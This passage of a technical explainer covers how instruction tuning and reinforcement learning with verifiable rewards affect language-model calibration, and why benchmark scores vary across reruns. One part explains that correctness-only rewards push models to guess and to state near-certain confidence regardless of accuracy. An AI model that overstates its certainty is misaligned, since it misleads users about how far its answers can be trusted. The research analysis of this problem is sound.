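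Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but said they couldn't claim causality. Later work suggests that size alone doesn't explain poor calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that overfitting can ruin calibration even under a proper scoring rule. But it found that in some newer families of image classifiers, calibration remained so good on unfamiliar data that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more. This kind of overfitting is also less likely when pretraining a language model, because the model typically sees most of its text only once or a few times.

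### What instruction tuning does to answer probabilities

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared calibration before and after instruction tuning and found a higher ECE afterwards, but it didn't examine how the probabilities had shifted. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to open-weight models from five providers. They asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they measured the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D.

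Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Their confidences were so similar that they could no longer be used to tell which answers to doubt. Müller and colleagues point out that ECE can hide this, since a model that is always close to 100% confident still gets a low ECE on an easy benchmark.

Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception to this effect, and results for reasoning models varied by provider. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the reasoning settled on one option early and the letter probabilities collapsed. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning covered several options at length, and calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. These comparisons are less clean than the ones between base and instruction-tuned models because the letter comes after a long chain of reasoning. Müller and colleagues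 hypothesize that differences in training explain the split, but they had no access to the training configurations.

"Instruction tuning" also covers methods with different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example answers, so it still uses log loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the answer that people preferred relative to the one they rejected. This objective isn't a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Their theory predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

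### A reward for correct answers only

RLVR drops the proper scoring rule. In GRPO, the most common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The algorithm then makes the steps in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. A lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation. Admitting ignorance gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the model has an incentive to guess, as it does under most benchmark scoring.

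In the yes/no example, suppose the passages are now 100 questions, and the model still can't distinguish the 80 whose answer is "yes" from the other 20. If it answers "yes" with the calibrated probability of 0.8, it is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If it always answers "yes", it is right on 80%. RLVR therefore moves the probability from 0.8 towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about any question.

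*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about complete solutions. The expected reward for a question is the total probability that the model places on solution paths that end in a correct answer. The paper states that, unless training also rewards variety, any optimal model puts a probability of 1 on a single correct path.

Their own proof shows only that the reward is at its maximum whenever no probability remains on wrong paths. Putting all the probability on a single correct path is one optimal solution, but so is splitting it evenly between three correct derivations. This is still enough to explain overconfidence about answers, because all the correct paths lead to the right answer and the model ends up certain of it.

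Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, with the model's thinking mode switched off. They measured confidence from the probability of the generated text. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Calibration error in the overconfident bins, where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

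The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than the exact values. The paper's text gives 0.312 and 0.362 as results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but these values match its averages over the five benchmarks. On AIME 2024 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505. The 0.98 is also inconsistent with the reported ECE, which can't be smaller than average confidence minus accuracy. With 60.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.248, average confidence can't be above about 0.85, so the 0.98 must come from other answers or another way of computing confidence.

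The error for overconfident bins is similarly puzzling. A sum over some of the bins can't exceed the sum over all of them, yet the error is 0.362 for the overconfident bins and 0.248 for all bins. Ma and colleagues most likely averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, those answers became more overconfident, but they made up at most about two-thirds of all answers after training.

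The result also depends on how confidence is obtained. When Ma and colleagues had the same models state their confidence in words, training lowered the error in overconfident bins from 0.426 to 0.363. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so after training the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

### When certainty does harm

Certainty doesn't hurt calibration on questions the model gets right. RLVR harms calibration only if that certainty carries over to questions the model still gets wrong.

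Ma and colleagues argue that a model that is certain about a training question will also be certain about similar questions, because its probabilities change smoothly as its input changes. Correctness can change abruptly, since changing one number in a problem can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This explains how certainty could spread to questions the model gets wrong, but finding out how far it spreads requires tests on new material.

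Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. On HotpotQA, RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other benchmarks, accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE increased from 0.40 to 0.46.

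After RLVR, the Brier score and ECE both equaled the error rate on HotpotQA and on the other benchmarks. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer would produce these results, as well as the observed AUROC of 0.50. Before training, average confidence could not have been above about 0.93. ECE therefore improved on HotpotQA because the gain in accuracy more than offset the rise in confidence. On the other benchmarks, there was no gain in accuracy to offset it.

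Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, got the opposite result on unfamiliar material. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems and tested it on maths, where accuracy rose from 43.9% to 56.4% and ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.335. Training on maths also lowered ECE on programming, from 0.418 to 0.315. Skill carried over between maths and programming, but not from HotpotQA to the benchmarks that Damani and colleagues chose, so RLVR seems to worsen ECE when a model's certainty generalises further than its accuracy.

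RLVR can also make a model more consistent but worse calibrated. In the yes/no example, two attempts by the honest model disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the questions. Its most common answer has 80% agreement and is right 80% of the time, so agreement is a perfectly calibrated measure of confidence. After training, the model always answers "yes", so two attempts never disagree, and a single attempt is right 80% of the time instead of 68%. But agreement is now 100%, which overstates the chance of being right by 20 percentage points.

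Ma and colleagues found that the variance of Qwen3-8B's confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 after training. They didn't test whether its repeated answers also agreed more often, and confidence scores can become more uniform even if the answers keep changing.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

If the trouble is that the reward ignores confidence, one repair is to include it. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence c after its answer and subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

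$$y-(c-y)^2$$

A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\bigr]=2pc-c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The last form separates the incentives for calibration and accuracy. The term (c − p)² is zero when the model's stated confidence c equals its true chance p of being right, so reporting p is always best for a given answer. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. With p = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.64 if the model reports 0.8 and 0.60 if it reports 1.

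RLCR still needs the reward for correctness, because under the Brier penalty alone a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Under RLCR, that strategy earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt earns on average when the model has some chance of being right.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0, so it would earn more whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for correctness can always outweigh this incentive to answer wrongly if the penalty is bounded, which is true of the Brier penalty but not of log loss.

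Compared with RLVR, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On the six other benchmarks, it reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, but the model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration did not come from this extra reasoning. When the ordinary RLVR model wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

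### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that rewarding calibration as well as correctness (RLCR) barely lowered accuracy compared with rewarding correctness alone (RLVR). RLCR scored 62.1% on HotpotQA against 63.0% for RLVR, and 72.7% against 72.9% when they trained and tested on maths. Ma and colleagues disagree, and offer a proof and experiments.

The proof applies to a model that is overconfident on a question but tends to be more confident in its right attempts at that question than in its wrong ones. For such a model, the change that would most improve accuracy partly opposes the change that would most improve calibration.

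Suppose a model makes four equally likely attempts, two right with a confidence of 0.95 and two wrong with a confidence of 0.85. Its average confidence is 0.90, but its accuracy is 0.50. If training can change only how often each attempt occurs, it can lower average confidence only by making the wrong attempts more frequent.

The example also shows a weakness in the proof. If training favours the right attempts instead, average confidence rises to 0.95 but accuracy rises to 100%, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05. The proof leaves out this improvement because it includes only how each change affects confidence and treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. The conflict is therefore between raising accuracy and lowering confidence, which isn't quite the same as improving calibration. The conflict also depends on confidence being tied to the choice of attempt,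 because a model that writes its confidence separately can learn to write a lower number after the same answer.

The theorem behind RLCR is compatible with the proof of conflicting gradients. Under the theorem, a model earns the highest possible reward by being both accurate and calibrated. The proof concerns individual training steps, where updates toward one goal can interfere with updates toward the other even when a model could achieve both. Whether they interfere enough to matter is an empirical question.

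Three groups have compared the methods. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the ECE of the stated confidence. DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation) is the method Ma and colleagues propose.

| Test | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 | not tested |
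| Ma and colleagues, maths | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

Ma and colleagues highlight AIME 2024, where RLCR scored 32.8% and RLVR 40.0%. With 30 problems and four passes, rerun noise alone could give each figure a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. Across all five maths benchmarks, RLCR was only 0.9 points behind an RLVR model that also had to state its confidence. The same RLVR model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to, so some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from calibration may come from asking the model to state its confidence.

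Other results point to a real loss. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR trailed RLVR on all five benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.7 points. Fan and colleagues trained each method three times and found RLCR behind by 2.4 points on maths and 2.8 on programming, with a margin of error of about one point on each average. A loss of two or three points seems a fair estimate for these models, which all have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

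DCPO tries to avoid the loss by rewarding the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the stated confidence tokens only for calibration. Ma and colleagues set the confidence target halfway between the attempt's result (1 or 0) and its group's success rate, which is less noisy than a single result. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258, which is better evidence of interference than the proof.

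In Fan and colleagues' tests, DCPO kept its accuracy, but its ECE on maths was no better than that of ordinary RLVR. Part of the reason may be that DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 80% of attempts at a question succeed, and the target is 0.9 for a right attempt and 0.4 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its attempts are wrong, its average penalty is 0.10 when it states 0.9 and 0.16 when it states the true success rate of 0.8, so the penalty favours overconfidence.

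Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, uses a squared difference, for which the best value in this example is 0.8. Instead of having the model write a number, it reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the probability of the first as a share of the two combined. Because this share varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly. A written number such as "0.9" is made of randomly sampled tokens, so ordinary reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise it after it has been sampled.

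In the reported experiments, CREDO beat RLVR, RLCR and DCPO in accuracy, ECE, AUROC and Brier score on both maths and programming. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on maths with an ECE of 0.094. Part of the accuracy gain comes from an additional component that gives more weight to attempts whose results differ from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. Without this weighting, accuracy in that run was 72.1%, still above RLVR's average of 70.6%. These results show that a model can become better calibrated without losing accuracy, but they don't show that calibration by itself makes a model more accurate.

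Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a different obstacle. Before any reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many responses were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, and they prove that the training signal for each number is at most proportional to how often the model writes it. A model that almost never writes "0.3" will therefore be slow to learn when 0.3 is appropriate.

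In their run of RLCR on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't improve. The model had mostly shifted weight among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Other groups had more success with the same base model. Fan and colleagues' version of RLCR raised AUROC on maths from 0.644 to 0.831, so RLCR doesn't always have this problem.

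To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, with examples that cover low, medium and high confidence equally. The examples include wrong answers, but the model learns only the low confidence from them, not the faulty reasoning. Adding this step to five confidence-training methods, including RLCR and DCPO, improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks with comparable accuracy.

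Calibration can also improve without any explicit reward for it. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the model predict whether each attempt will pass a check, then give extra weight to the attempts it predicted wrongly. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures ended at 34.2% with their baseline method and at 20.9% to 24.9% with the extra weighting. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to between 64.0% and 65.8%. But a control that gave the extra weight to random attempts also raised accuracy, to 65.4%, and left the share of predicted successes that failed at 33.3%. Overconfidence therefore fell because the extra weight went to wrong predictions, but the gain in accuracy didn't depend on them.

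## Why does the same model score differently when a test is repeated?

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens, but a rerun can still give a different score. Rounding in the hardware adds unintended variation, and so do the tools and computers that agents work with.

### Random choice of tokens

At any temperature above 0, the software picks each new token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If "search" has a probability of 0.6 and "check" has 0.4, a number below 0.6 gives "search" and a higher one gives "check". Even if two runs have a 99.9% chance of agreeing on each next token, they have only a 37% chance of being identical after 1,000 tokens. Their final answers may still match, because two differently worded derivations can reach the same number.

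An evaluator can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Wang calls this brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. A slightly retrained model assigns tokens slightly different probabilities, so the same random numbers soon pick different tokens.

### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps the equivalent of only two or three decimal digits, and each token requires billions of such operations.

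A user who sends the same request twice can get different rounding because of other people's traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of additions and can change the rounding. A common explanation is instead that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

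Rounding can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run had "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while another had "know" at 46.64% and "have" at 46.65%. At temperature 0, the first run wrote "know" and the second wrote "have".

Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

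Such differences also change scores. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups, covering two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), about the same as if a fair coin had decided whether each answer was correct. The two models that didn't reason at length varied by less than 2 points on these problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, all four models had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.6 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation practically disappeared on AIME and was at most 0.23 points on MATH-500.

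### Making inference deterministic

Software can avoid batch effects by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes it somewhat slower, because the fastest way to divide the work among cores depends on how much work there is. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved deterministic version.

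vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added deterministic modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes produced exactly the same numbers when they varied the batch, split a prompt into chunks, or reused stored results from an earlier request. They also compared the numbers a model computes while writing a text with those it computes when reading the same text back. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison and SGLang's passed with one of two software options. For Gemma 3 4B, both modes had mismatches in every category.

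A mismatch may be too small to change a token, but it means the mode doesn't guarantee identical output. The researchers' own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they proved mathematically that its scheduling and storage can't affect the result. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than either program's default mode.

Speed seems to be the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput fell by 56% when one request in a batch needed deterministic treatment, because the whole batch had to go through the slower software. The paper suggests that this slowdown is why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to a repeatable shape so that most of the fast software can still be used.

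Deterministic inference makes a score reproducible but not more representative. If two tokens are nearly tied, a different GPU or a trivial change to the prompt may still change which one the model picks.

### Tools and environments

An agent's result also depends on the computer it works on. A download may fail, a website may respond slowly, or a program may run out of memory. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same model but six different limits on computing resources. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources.

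Part of the improvement came from fewer crashes. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, often when a brief rise in memory use made the system shut down the agent's environment. Tripling the limits reduced these failures to 2.1% but didn't significantly raise the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits then raised the score by almost 4 points, while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points. With ample memory, agents could solve tasks in ways that were impossible before, such as by installing large software packages.

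Changing the memory limit changes the test, so the 6-point difference isn't random variation between reruns. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, where raising the available memory fivefold added 1.54 points. But even when the limits stay the same, a brief memory spike can make an attempt fail on one run and not on another. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, though it didn't measure the effect.

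Environments can also change gradually. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that tasks can break after release because they rely on outside software that changes. Its audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks, and repairing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later adopted Anthropic's method of setting resource limits. Version 4.0 gives agents eight hours for each task and repairs 19 tasks that were unreliable or badly specified.

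Agents' scores can vary between runs even when the environment stays the same. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use business software through a web browser, and the evaluators restore the software to the same state before every run. The best of three attempts still scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, on a scale that gives partial credit.

### 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified

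*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much all these sources change a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. In each task, the agent must fix a reported problem, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded.

The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, first at the model's recommended temperature and then at 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations gave 60,000 attempts.

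The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These figures are consistent, because the best and worst of ten results are typically about three standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is more useful because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs.

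| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any configuration, and in some it was higher. Those increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

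Tiny rounding differences cause as much variation as deliberate random choice because an agent's first different token changes what it reads next, and every later step builds on that. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0, which is still near the start of the work.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

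In the first run, the model correctly guessed a file's location and searched only that file. It then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the attempt failed. In the second run, the model searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and put the method in the right place. The choice of words probably influenced the first search, but it may not have decided the outcome, because the runs could also have diverged at any later step.

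### How much of the variation lies within tasks

The average scores don't show how many tasks an agent solves reliably, so Bjarnason and colleagues also report pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) and pass@5 (at least one does).

| Agent | pass^5 | Accuracy | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If Devstral-2 were like model B, with the same 63.5% chance on every task, its pass^5 would be 10% and its pass@5 would be 99%. If it were like model A, both would be 63.5%. The standard deviation of its score indicates where it lies between these extremes.

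With an accuracy of 0.635, the total variance of a single outcome is 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232. The variance identity splits this into rerun noise, the average of p(1 − p), and differences in difficulty. If results on different tasks vary independently, the rerun noise is the number of tasks times the variance of the score. Devstral-2's standard deviation was 1.1 points, or 0.011, so this gives

$$500 \times 0.011^2 = 0.0605$$

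This within-task variance is 26% of the total variance in outcomes (0.232). The other 74% comes from some tasks being harder for the agent than others.

Because ten runs give only a rough standard deviation, it's worth checking this share in another way. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the chance that five attempts give mixed results, which for Devstral-2 is 0.271. With x = p(1 − p), the chance of mixed results on one task is

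$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5 = 5x-5x^2$$

The average of x − x² is therefore 0.271/5 = 0.054. Since x can't exceed 0.25, x² is at most a quarter of x, so the average of x must be between 0.054 and 0.072. Rerun noise is then 23% to 31% of the total, which agrees with the first estimate. The same calculation gives 33% to 44% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

### An audit in which reruns barely mattered

Scores on other tests vary much less. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can turn a request into correctly written commands for other software. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash ten times each at temperature 0. Only one task changed between right and wrong across runs for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference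 between two runs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, 0.91 and 1.1 points, respectively.

The researchers also reworded the requests in four ways without changing the task, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report spreads of 5 to 21 points between wordings and conclude that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But the rewording spreads are standard deviations of the differences between individual outcomes, while the rerun figures are for whole scores, in which most such differences cancel out. The average scores under the four wordings differed by at most 2 points.

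A spread of 5 points means that only two of 750 paired outcomes changed, while a spread of 21 points means that 33 changed. The audit also gives spreads between individual outcomes for reruns, which allow a fairer comparison between rewording and rerunning. On that scale, rewording caused about 4.5 times as much variation as rerunning for the 8B model, 1.7 times as much for Gemini, and no more for the 70B model.

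The reruns were steadier than those on SWE-bench mainly because the tasks were short. Each required one response, with no tool output to read and no further steps, so there was little else for a changed word to affect. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, by contrast, made about 31 tool calls per attempt. In the audit, the share of variance within tasks, calculated the same way as for Devstral-2, was between 0.3% and 6%. Chen, Qian and colleagues say their results shouldn't be generalised to agents whose errors depend on the environment or on long-term planning.

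### More variation than coin flips predict

Estimates like those for Devstral-2 treat each attempt as an independent flip of a biased coin, with a separate bias for each task. Several groups have found that a simple coin model predicts too little variation. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek used a model in which the chance of success depends only on an agent's general ability and a task's difficulty. Adding a parameter that lets the chance vary around this prediction greatly improved the fit on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The rankings of agents hardly changed, but the uncertainty around their scores was substantially larger.

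*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software security flaws, found the same pattern. A statistical model with extra variation had a better predictive fit, by about seven standard errors. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also got a better fit with extra variation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools.

Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion. It can have two causes, which affect reruns in opposite ways. One is that an agent may be better at some tasks, and worse at others, than the coin model predicts. Suppose the coin model predicts a success rate of 0.5 on two tasks, but the agent always solves the first and never the second. Five attempts at each task give five successes on the first and none on the second, which is far more uneven than fair coins would usually produce. Yet the agent's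 total score never changes, so this kind of overdispersion makes reruns steadier than the coin model predicts.

The other cause is that results within a run are linked. For instance, a slow server may make many tasks fail in the same run. Even a weak link matters, because errors that move together don't cancel out in the average. If the random parts of Devstral-2's 500 results had a correlation of only 0.01 within each run, the variance of its score would be about six times as large, and the standard deviation would rise from 1.1 to 2.7 points.

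A better fit alone doesn't identify the cause. Bjarnason and colleagues' data allow a partial test, because pass^5 and pass@5 can be used to predict how much the scores should vary if the tasks in a run aren't linked. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the predicted standard deviation is 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed one was 1.1. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the prediction is 1.2 to 1.4 points and the observed value was 1.5, a difference within the error expected from ten runs. Links between tasks therefore seem to have been weak in these two cases. Where they are stronger, spreading runs over different times and days, as Anthropic advises, would help.

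### Comparing two models item by item

People usually run a benchmark to find out whether one model is better than another. The comparison has to account for both rerun noise, which Wang calls prediction noise, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and doesn't shrink with more attempts per question.

A paired comparison reduces data noise by subtracting the two models' results on each question before averaging. If both models find the same questions hard, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. The variance of the difference on a single question is

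$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance between two models' scores on each question is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and an unpaired comparison ignores it. Dividing the variance of the per-question score differences by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the models' overall scores. A difference of about two standard errors is statistically significant by the usual 5% criterion.

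Wang calculates how much two models' scores must differ on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise when both models have an accuracy of around 50%. An unpaired comparison of single runs has a standard error of 6 points, so the scores must differ by about 12 points. Pairing the results or averaging many attempts reduces the required difference to 8 points. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the remaining prediction noise.

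In a paired comparison of single runs, only the questions on which the models disagree count. If one model alone solves $W_A$ questions and the other alone solves $W_B$, the difference in standard errors is approximately

$$z=\frac{W_A-W_B}{\sqrt{W_A+W_B}}$$

Suppose two agents, both as consistent as Devstral-2, each run once on 500 tasks, and one scores 2 points higher, a lead of ten tasks. Even two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 2 × 0.0605 × 500 ≈ 60 tasks. If the two agents disagree on 60 tasks, a ten-task lead means a split of 35 to 25, which gives a z of only 1.3. A 2-point lead in single runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, even under the more powerful test.

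Wang also gives a real example from SWE-bench Verified, comparing two models trained from the same starting point. In an unpaired analysis, the apparently weaker model came out ahead on many random resamples of the 500 tasks. A paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance. When Wang also averaged the results over five successive stages of training, the z-score rose to 3.5. These models were so similar that data noise contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as prediction noise. For pairs of different models, Wang found that prediction noise was still usually larger, which is why averaging helps so much.

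### How many runs a 2-point difference needs

The number of runs depends on whether the conclusion is meant to hold only for the tasks in the benchmark or also for similar tasks. For the same tasks, only rerun noise matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of each model's score between runs and d the true difference between the models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each model needs

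$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a 2-point difference needs 15.7 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, or nine runs per model. With Devstral-2's 1.1 points, five are enough. A 1-point difference needs four times as many, or 36 runs at the median σ.

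Wang compares the first situation to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only those questions matter. Most benchmarks are supposed to measure a more general ability, so the calculation should include data noise. Let V be the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' success rates. If both models are as consistent as Devstral-2, their combined rerun noise is 2 × 0.0605 = 0.121, and K attempts at each of 500 tasks give a standard error of

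$$\sqrt{\frac{V+0.121/K}{500}}$$

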